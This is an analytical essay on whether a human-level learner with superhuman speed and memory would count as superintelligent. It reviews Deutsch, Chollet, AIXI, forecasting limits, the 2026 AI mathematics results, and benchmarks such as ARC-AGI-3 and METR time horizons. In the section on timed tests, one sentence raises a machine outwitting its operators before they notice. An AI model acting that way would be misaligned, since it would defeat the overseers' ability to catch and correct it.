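The first premise is hard to dispute, but it would also be true of a poodle with enough patience. In a 1997 message, Bostrom described a way to make genius dogs. Twenty poodles would learn the basic operations of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a universal computer, with coloured lights as input and pushes of a paw as output. After their brains were uploaded to an enormous computer, they would carry out a program for a genius-level mind one step at a time, with the majority's answer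 taken at each step in case some of them got bored. The next day, Bostrom (1997) called the message "rather silly" and agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the individual dogs, which might compute a new theory of gravity without understanding any of it.

So a brain that can run any program can't necessarily understand everything. Deutsch would say that people have a program for creating explanations and dogs don't. This may be true, but the fact that brains are universal computers doesn't prove it, or prove that the human program is the best one.

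A mind may also be able to compute something in principle but not in time to be useful. Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, and says that people could not solve some versions of it within the age of the universe. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe, and one a thousand times faster would still need ten times the age of the universe. But a standard method from the 1960s, which stores the best partial routes and reuses them, takes about a trillion steps, so the original computer could finish in less than 20 minutes at a billion steps a second.

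In Deutsch's sense both methods have the same reach, because both find the route eventually. For anyone who wants to visit the cities, the better method helps far more than a thousandfold increase in speed. Deutsch could reply that people invented the better method and can learn it. But the combined system has to find such methods itself, and soon enough to be useful. People can always add speed and memory, but this doesn't help if they would need more than anyone could build.

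More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which Patel described as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said nothing about their hardware prevents it, except in people with brain damage. He attributed the differences between people to their software, meaning what they have learned and what they want. Brett Hall, he said, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while some of Deutsch's relatives who had to emigrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

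Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that researchers control for only a few of the possible influences. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some aspect of appearance that twins share. This is possible, but nobody has identified the trait, and genes that affect thinking are a simpler explanation. A genetic influence wouldn't refute Deutsch, however, because he accepts that genes can supply software as well as hardware, and thinks people can change that software.

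Whether he is right about that matters a great deal for the combined system. If people can keep improving the way they think, a fast copy of an ordinary physicist will eventually think as well as Einstein, and Finney is wrong. If their way of thinking hardly changes after 25, the copy will still be an ordinary physicist after a thousand years.

Deutsch's view of apes makes his position harder to defend. He guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, even though it has far less memory than a person. If so, the most important difference between apes and people is their mental program, not their speed or memory, and it is unclear why no program could improve on the human one. Deutsch holds that anyone who thinks something is impossible must explain why. This is a fair reply to Rees, but it works less well against someone who thinks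 that people could understand a certain theory once they had it, but would need ten thousand years to find it.

### Chollet's bound

François Chollet thinks a mind could learn better than people do, but not much better. In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how well a learner turns experience into general knowledge, and no learner can extract more from its experience than is there. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further polishing makes little difference. He concedes that individual people, even smart ones, aren't quite at the bound.

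Suppose a learner has to work out which of 1,024 equally likely rules a machine follows, and each observation gives a yes or a no. Each observation can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining rules, so no learner, however intelligent, can reliably find the rule in fewer than ten. Becoming more intelligent could therefore save at most a third of the observations for someone who needs 15, but almost all of them for someone who needs 10,000. So Chollet needs two premises, that there is a bound and that able people are near it.

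The first premise is true in this example, but a learner near the bound can still be at a serious disadvantage. The table shows how many rules remain possible after a given number of observations, assuming both learners make steady progress.

| Observations | Perfect learner | Learner who needs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 256 |
| 6 | 16 | 64 |
| 9 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 |

If only nine observations are available, the perfect learner has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing the rule, and the weaker learner has a 1 in 16 chance. This difference could matter a great deal for a new disease with nine known patients. Speed may help the weaker learner a little, because it can recheck the nine cases for anything it missed.

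### How near the bound people are

In theory, the best possible learner is AIXI, an imaginary agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count more. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted programs.

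Its method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, needs remarkably little evidence. Suppose it predicts a series of yeses and noes by always choosing the answer with more weight behind it. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the shortest program that produces the series is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, that program starts with a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰ and is never eliminated. The method can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, even if the series never ends.

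No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, so no real machine could be AIXI. It is useful as a proof that general learning has a limit, but it doesn't show how near people are to that limit. For example, nobody knows the length of the shortest program for being a good lawyer. The limit also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Yudkowsky notes that this choice makes only a bounded difference to the amount of evidence needed. That is reassuring for a learner with a million observations, but for one with only a few dozen, the choice of language could account for most of the evidence needed.

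Suppose one of the 1,024 rules turns up half the time. A learner who knows this can check that rule first, and will need one observation half the time and about 11 otherwise, an average of six. The bound of ten applies only to learners who have no reason to favour any rule. Better expectations about the world reduce the evidence a learner needs, and evolution may not have given people the best ones.

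Towell makes a similar objection to Chollet using the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do badly on others. Towell concludes that people are near the optimum only for the sort of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of about seven companions or planning about seven steps with a tool.

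Chollet used the same theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Yudkowsky's reply to him also applies to Towell. Most of the "possible problems" have no pattern, so even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails. It doesn't matter if a learner does badly on these, because the real world is orderly, and in an orderly world some methods are more general than others. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether people are near the optimum on unfamiliar problems or far from it.

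Yudkowsky illustrates generality with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts coin tosses by counting. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. The rule works for any biased coin. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate settles at one in three. A person soon notices the pattern and predicts every toss correctly, while someone betting by Laplace's rule is right only two times in three.

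Laplace's rule, which predicts coin tosses from the number of past heads and tails, is a simple example of a learner that speed would not improve. It ignores the order of the tosses, so it would miss any pattern in that order even if it ran a billion times faster. People can find patterns that Laplace's rule misses, and Solomonoff induction would find patterns that people miss. It isn't known how many of those patterns are useful, or how many of them a machine we could build would find.

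Sotala looks for evidence in human biology and careers. He expects the returns to better learning to diminish sharply at some point, but sees no obvious reason why that point should be the human level. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on limited energy and work with unreliable cells, and these constraints are unrelated to how much a better learner would gain.

Within the human range, extra ability still seems to help people achieve more. Sotala cites a long-running study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people, which compared the top and bottom quarters of the most able 1%. In the top quarter, 32% earned doctorates and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 20% and 3.8% in the bottom quarter. The relative difference was larger for tenured posts at leading American universities, at 3% against 0.4%. If extra ability had stopped helping at this level, the two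 groups should have done about equally well. However, people compete for scarce tenured posts, so a tiny lead in ability may be enough to decide who gets one.

Sotala also suggests how a machine might learn from fewer examples. Chess players improve fastest by guessing each of a grandmaster's moves and, when they guess wrong, working out what they missed. People can't keep this up for long, but a machine with enough computing power could do it with everything it observes. This advantage comes more from speed than from better learning, since people already use the method and only lack the stamina.

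In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the median human used about twice as many actions as GPT-6 Astra, which is the best evidence that ordinary people are some way from the bound. This doesn't refute Chollet's claim, which was about smart people. Astra's training may also have given it an advantage.

### Forecasting and irreducible error

For some tasks, the limit on performance depends more on the world than on the learner. If a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, the best anyone can do is predict heads every time and be wrong 30% of the time. Error that no method can remove is called irreducible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, believe that irreducible error is high in many fields and that people are already close to the limit. They think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where AI far outperforms people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully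 outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

Noah Smith had a similar idea in 2025. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao's advice on where to have lunch would be that of a fairly smart normal person. Much better advice about lunch may not be possible.

Experience helps only where there is something to learn and the learner finds out whether they were right. Sotala reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions, in which weather forecasters, astronomers and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A parole officer who worked for a thousand years without learning how most cases turned out would presumably not improve much. Speed and memory are of little use in such fields without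 better feedback.

Even so, most forecasters are well short of the limit. In a forecasting contest, the best members of psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whom he called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than its other members predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of the questions were outside the superforecasters' expertise, and some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting. They broke each question into many possible causes and weighed them separately, so they seem to have done better mainly by thinking well.

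In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

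Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts the tie. If both teams are near the limit, the bots should catch up quickly and then stop improving. But bots that were going to overtake the professionals would also draw level at some point. Two close seasons after such a rapid rise are slight evidence of a limit. The Metaculus Cup is slight evidence against one. However, the winner of a large contest usually needs some luck, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking mainly of teams.

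Near the limit, it is also hard to tell which forecaster is better. On the Brier scale that Tetlock used, lower scores are better and always answering 50% earns 0.5. If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.42 and one who says 60% will average 0.44. It would take more than 300 such questions to distinguish them with any confidence.

The limit on forecasting accuracy can also move. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. It improved because forecasters learned what to measure, not because the weather became more regular. If bots find new signals in this way, they could outperform the professionals, even if both now do about as well as current information allows. But a clear lead wouldn't prove that the bots think better, because they can read far more about each question.

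### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics doesn't have this kind of irreducible error, so a better thinker could do far better. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in the language Lean, whose community certified it the day after its release. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

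The proof was one of many results from the same period. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

One explanation is that the machines think better than mathematicians do. Generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, which suggests that they needed more than extra time. The results also don't look like they came from trying huge numbers of cases. That method is best suited to finding counterexamples, but djbinder found that only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

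The history of science also gives some reason to doubt that more thinking is enough. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of scientists rose at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the total number of significant advances hardly changed. Others replied that the early scientists had solved the easy problems. If so, the results of 2026 are more impressive, because the remaining problems were hard. The commenter instead blamed poor organisation, and AI agents may be much easier to organise than scientists.

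The other explanation is that the machines think about as well as good mathematicians but do much more of it. OpenAI's agents put around 7,000 working years into the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. At that rate, they could do almost 350,000 working years in six months. If the world has 50,000 research mathematicians, they together do 25,000 in the same time, mostly on less famous problems. Solving 32 problems in half a year is 16 times the record human rate, so the quantity of thinking could explain it, provided AI companies used that much computing on famous problems. The models also know more mathematics than any person. A proof that connects two distant fields may need only the ability of a good specialist who has mastered both.

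The length of the Riemann proof is consistent with the machine learning either better than humans or only faster. At 100 lines a day, one person would need about 680 working years to write the 17 million lines of the long version, but only about three to write the 76,000 lines of the short one. A mathematician would therefore have had time to write the short proof, and people lacked the idea. But the machine may have found the short proof by working through the long one first, which no person would have had time to do.

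So far, people can follow the machines' results, at least with help. When an AI model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in July, Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution, according to Noahpinion. This is what Deutsch would expect of universal explainers who can use a machine's speed and memory. But the episode doesn't show that Tao or anyone else would have found the solution.

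It is also unclear whether the models learn well. They have trained on far more proofs and exercises than any student could get through, so their skill may come from the amount of practice. If they learn less from each example than people do, then superhuman mathematics doesn't require superhuman learning, which supports the argument's second step. The same may not hold in other fields. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, points out that outside subjects like mathematics and coding, even a very smart reasoner can't produce missing facts by reasoning.

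Experiments could help distinguish better thinking from more thinking. Researchers could also apply Finney's test to machines by giving last year's model a thousand times as much thinking time and checking whether it matches this year's results. If its performance levels off well below them, the newer model is doing something that extra time doesn't provide. Researchers could also give an AI and a group of good mathematicians the same library and the same number of working hours on new problems. If the AI still did much better, the number of hours could not explain the difference.

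To test whether a mind learns better than humans, researchers would need to give both a small, fixed number of observations about an unfamiliar subject and as much time as they wanted to think. Famous open problems in mathematics wouldn't work, because a mathematician can nearly always work out another example, so the number of observations isn't fixed.

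## How tests of general intelligence treat learning, speed and memory

A machine that learned like a gifted student but worked a thousand times faster would give the same exam answers much sooner. The examiner could award marks for the time saved, leave time out of the score, or slow the machine down so that its speed made no difference. Examiners face the same choice about memory. A machine with both advantages can score far above any person if speed and memory earn marks, but otherwise it scores about the same as the student. Anyone who designs a test of general intelligence therefore takes a side, intentionally or not, on whether such a machine would be a superintelligence.

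### Chollet's measure

Chollet's 2019 measure gives no marks for speed. In words that ARC Prize quotes, it equates a system's intelligence with its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure allows for what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from its training. Without most of its subscripts, the formula is:

I = average over T of [ ω × θ × sum over C of ( p × GD / (P + E) ) ]

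| Symbol | Meaning | Value in a contract-law example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The learner's intelligence over the chosen scope of tasks | To be calculated |
| T | One task in that scope | Handling contract cases |
| ω | How much the examiner values skill at the task | 1 |
| θ | The level of skill the learner has to reach | 1 |
| C | A curriculum, meaning one course of training that gets the learner to that level | The casebook and exercises |
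| p | The probability of that curriculum | 1 |
| GD | Generalization difficulty, the share of the full solution that the training cases alone don't call for | 0.5 |
| P | Priors, the share of the solution the learner had before training | 0.2 |
| E | Experience, the relevant new information the learner received in training | 0.8 |

GD, P and E are fractions of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long for contract law, although a real one would be far longer. The student's general knowledge covers 200 bits and the course supplies the other 800, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. The shortest program that solves the exercises contains only half of what new cases require, so GD is 0.5. The student therefore scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

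The combined system learns the same amount from the same cases, so it also scores 0.5. The formula doesn't include time, so the score is the same even though the system took five hours and the student took 5,000. Chollet also left out computation, energy and risk, though he mentioned them as other kinds of efficiency that one could measure.

Memory does affect the score. The formula counts any relevant information that the learner lacks at the time, so information that is forgotten and studied again counts twice. If the student forgets a quarter of the course and has to repeat it, E rises to 1.0 and the score falls to 0.42. The combined system forgets nothing and stays at 0.5. However, knowledge from before the course doesn't raise the score. After studying a dozen other legal systems, the combined system might start with P at 0.7 and need an E of only 0.3, but it would still score 0.5.

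By this measure, the combined system is at most slightly more intelligent than the student, no matter how many fields it has mastered. But if its speed means it needs fewer new examples, E falls and its score rises as it would for a better learner.

Nobody can calculate exact scores, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula may also not capture everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that intelligence, as people intuitively understand it, is just efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This seems right, since many people would call a lawyer with four thousand years of practice highly intelligent even if she learned no faster than anyone else.

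### Reward over all computable tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measured how well an agent does across all tasks, not how efficiently it learns them. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = sum over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, in which the agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

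Under this formula, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but the formula gives chess little weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations would score higher, because it picks up simple patterns in many environments.

Better memory raises the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down". An agent that doesn't remember its last action can't learn to alternate, but one whose table covers the last two steps can. Looking ahead also helps. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next step never climbs.

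Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for thinking time. It treats an agent as a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. They left out thinking time deliberately, arguing that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If physics limits every machine anyway, the definition doesn't need to mention it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. They also pointed out that people wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

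The measure rewards learning from few observations. If an environment gives half a point for the right choice in the first cycle, a quarter in the second and so on, an agent that needs three cycles to find the rule loses seven eighths of the reward. Thinking time does not affect the score, even if the agent takes a century before its first move.

The combined system's score is hard to compare with a person's because the formula doesn't specify how long the person may think. If the person can take a thousand times as long over each move as the system does, the two should do equally well, apart from any advantage the system gets from its memory. If both have to move within a minute, the system gets the equivalent of almost 17 hours of human thought, and it will do better wherever more thought leads to better moves.

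Like Chollet's measure, the universal intelligence measure can't be computed, and AIXI, the agent that would score highest on it, can't be built. Legg and Veness developed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but warned that turning the definition into a test is "not straightforward".

### Adding a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, objected to rating a very slow agent as equal to a very quick one with the same results. They also worried that a definition that ignores time makes intelligence look too easy to build, since a program could try every possibility with no time limit. But they acknowledged that psychologists usually distinguish tests of speed from tests of potential, and put intelligence tests in the second group, because many hard problems seem to defeat less intelligent people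 however long they try.

A test can't easily reward speed without also rewarding haste. If an agent's score is its total reward within an hour, an agent that is barely better than random can win by making a huge number of moves. Averaging the reward per move prevents this, but it lets an agent make random moves until it happens to be ahead and then stop.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that uses environments in which random play earns nothing on average, so speed without intelligence scores zero. The test also counts fewer moves if an agent stops early. An agent that makes 100 moves in the first minute of a ten-minute test and then stops gets credit only for its first ten.

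The final version of the test works for agents of any speed. It starts with a very simple environment and a time slot of one microsecond. Each new slot is 50% longer than the last, and the environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. A person can't do anything in a microsecond and so scores zero at first, but within a few seconds the slots are long enough for a human to react.

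A one-hour test has about 52 of these slots. A person who needs at least a second to act can act in about the last 17, while the combined system, which needs a millisecond, can act in about 34. If both earn the same average reward once they can act, the system scores twice as high as the person. In a year-long test, the system can act in 57 slots and the person in 40, so the system's score is about 1.4 times the person's. With unlimited time, the lead disappears. The examiner therefore decides how much speed matters by choosing the length of the test.

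This is fairer than a definition that fixes the answer in advance, but it leaves open which test length is right. A short test suits the question of whether the machine could outwit its operators before they notice. The limiting case of unlimited time is more relevant to questions such as whether it could produce a theory that no human would ever find.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, proposes a test that gives points directly for speed and memory. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test has ten components, each worth 10% of the score. They come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of studies of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

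| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

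Speed and the three kinds of memory make up 40% of the score. GPT-5 earned only 11 of those 40 points, against 46 of the other 60, although computers are supposed to be good at speed and memory. Part of the reason is that GPT-5 handled images and sound slowly. On the speed tests, it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, but nothing for reacting to a signal, comparing images or moving a pointer.

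Its zero for long-term storage has a different cause. A computer can store any file perfectly, but this component tests whether the system can retain and apply what it learned recently, such as a new balance-sheet format someone explained earlier in the week. The "memory" points therefore partly measure continual learning, which the combined system has by definition.

Developers can hide weaknesses in a model's memory. According to *A Definition of AGI*, they often make up for poor long-term storage with a huge context window, and for unreliable recall by connecting the model to a search engine. These substitutes work for many tasks, but the paper argues that they are inefficient and inadequate for work that builds on weeks of experience.

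Weighting the ten components equally has a large effect on the total. If reasoning counted for half the score and the other nine components shared the rest, GPT-4 would fall from 27% to 15% and GPT-5 would rise from 57% to 63%. "A Definition of AGI" also compares a mind to an engine that can't do better than its weakest part. If the lowest component set the overall score, both models would get zero. The paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. It warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

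For the combined system, the bigger problem is that no component can exceed 10%. A machine that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same single point for reading speed as one that reads at about human speed. After some study, the combined system would score 100%, as would a very capable adult. The scale counts speed and memory as part of intelligence, but only up to the human level, so it can't identify a superintelligence of any kind. In August 2026, the project's website still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

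### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt to measure skill acquisition in the sense meant here. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The designers used only ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

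If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the player takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is its square, 25%. A player who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The game doesn't advance between moves, and neither thinking nor internal tool use affects the score. ARC Prize meant the action count to stand for every kind of efficiency, including time and computation, and to penalise systems that blindly try everything. But a fast system can test a thousand theories about a game internally between one move and the next and still be scored as an efficient learner.

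A player who beats the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, gives the same figure, although the formula as ARC Prize printed it works out at 132%. Either way, nobody can score more than 100% on a whole game, so extra credit on one level can only make up for losses on another. In a game with five levels, a player who gets 78% on the first three and 115% on the last two gets full marks, and so does one who finishes every level in a tenth of the baseline. The combined system and a learner far better than any human could therefore both score 100%.

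The "median human" baseline leaves out people who didn't complete the level. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game, so if four of them finished a level, the baseline was the third-best of ten people. On the other hand, ARC Prize paid players $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so they may have used more moves than they needed. They also had to stop after at most 30 minutes, a limit that doesn't apply to the machines.

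When the test launched in March 2026, people had solved every game, but the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1%.

These scores may have understated how well the models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to reproduce the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in interpreting the pictures. But the text versions may have been easier in other ways, since some of the original puzzles are spatial and can't be translated exactly.

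ARC Prize argued that the format wasn't the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers at Duke University gave it software designed for a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that software. The first result shows that the model could read the grid well enough to win with the right help, but not that it could work out for itself what mattered in the grid.

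### One model with two scores

By November 2026, the scores were far higher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same setups in September.

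The two setups differ in what the model remembers. A language model doesn't automatically keep its reasoning from one move to the next, so software called a harness has to pass it along. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The adapted one preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

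This dispute predates Astra: The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with its reasoning retained and argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every model, without special settings, keeps comparisons fair.

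GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is only partly due to OpenAI's software, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the software all the credit. The adapted harness provides memory but, as ARC Prize describes it, contains no strategies for the games, whereas people designed the software from Duke with particular games in mind. With the adapted harness, Astra still had to work out the rules of each game, and ARC Prize observed it writing them down as logical statements in a shorthand it had invented.

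The human players also kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapted setup is probably the fairer comparison of how well people and machines learn. But the standard setup tests another useful ability, which is deciding what is worth writing down. Claude's lead over Astra on the standard setup could come from better learning, better notes or both.

For the combined system, the gap between the two setups matters more than either score. The same model, with the same training, gained 30 to 37 points when it had a better memory, so some of what looked like poor learning in the standard scores was forgetting. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra's run cost less with the better memory, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. These results support the view that memory and learning are hard to separate, at least when the memory is the model's record of its own recent thinking. They are weaker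 evidence about the value of remembering a large body of knowledge.

Practice could also have raised the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers' models had trained, perhaps unintentionally, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the tests' number code for colours, which nobody had given it. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. That makes practice less useful, but a developer could still invent thousands of unfamiliar games and train a model on them. It would then be hard to tell whether the model had become better at learning or only at this kind of game.

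### Long tasks and easy questions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do and doesn't try to separate learning from skill. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on easier tasks. Most of the tasks involve software.

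A model's time horizon is measured in the hours a task takes a person, so the model's own speed doesn't affect it. A model that finishes a 27-hour task in ten minutes has the same horizon as one that takes a week. A better memory probably does lengthen the horizon, because a programming task can fail in its last hour if the programmer has forgotten a decision from the first.

METR's measure also rewards stored skill. The skilled person's 27 hours don't include the years spent learning to program, and a model may succeed because its training covered many similar problems. For example, a task might take an expert two hours and a newcomer 20, because the newcomer first has to learn an unfamiliar programming language. A model that succeeds gets the same credit whether it already knew the language or had to learn it during the task, as the newcomer did.

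The combined system's time horizon would therefore depend on what it had studied. It might fail every programming task on its first morning and by evening complete tasks that take a person a month, even though its ability to learn had not changed. Time horizons are useful for judging which work a machine can take over, but they are a poor guide to whether it learns like a person.

A model with a long time horizon can also make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model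 can do and hide the worst.

Speed can correct some of these mistakes. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it can answer three times and take the majority, which is right about 99.7% of the time. A machine running at a thousand times human speed could do this for every question and still be much faster than a person. But repetition doesn't help if the model misreads a picture the same way each time. Misjudged images caused 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A machine with this weakness would fall short of superintelligence in the most common sense of the term, which covers easy domains as well as hard ones.

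### What a test for the combined system would hold fixed

The table compares the scores of the gifted student and the combined system on each measure.

| Measure | Credit for speed | Credit for memory | The combined system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet's 2019 measure | None | A little for not forgetting, none for earlier knowledge | Same as the student's or slightly higher |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Only if more thought improves the moves | Yes | Depends on how long the student may think |
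| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, timed test | Yes, especially in short tests | Yes | Higher, but by less in longer tests |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Up to the human level | Up to the human level | At most 100%, which the student could also reach |
| ARC-AGI-3 | None, though thinking is free | Depends on the setup | At most 100%, which the student could also reach |
| METR's time horizon | None | Yes, including stored skill | Much higher after enough study |

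None of these measures can test the argument's second step, that superhuman speed and memory would raise the performance of a human-level learner far above that of the best people. A suitable test would first have to establish that the machine learns about as well as a person, and then measure how much speed and memory improve its performance.

For the first part, the examiners would need to control for stored knowledge, the number of examples, thinking time and access to notes. Stored knowledge is the easiest to control, because they can make up a subject. They could write a legal code for an imaginary country and 40 judgments by its courts, give the same material to the machine and a group of gifted students, and ask for rulings in 100 new cases.

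Thinking time is harder to equalise, since nobody knows how much of a machine's reasoning corresponds to an hour of human thought. The examiners could avoid this problem by testing the machine with many time limits and publishing its score at each. They could also vary how much of its notes and reasoning the machine can keep. This wouldn't give it a human working memory, but it would show how much its results depend on having more memory.

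For the second part, the examiners would keep the 40 judgments and remove the other limits in turn, first on time, then on memory, then on the number of copies. They should now compare the machine with the best legal scholars, who would get several months and ordinary software. The cases would have to be hard enough that even these scholars get some wrong, or the machine would have no room to do better.

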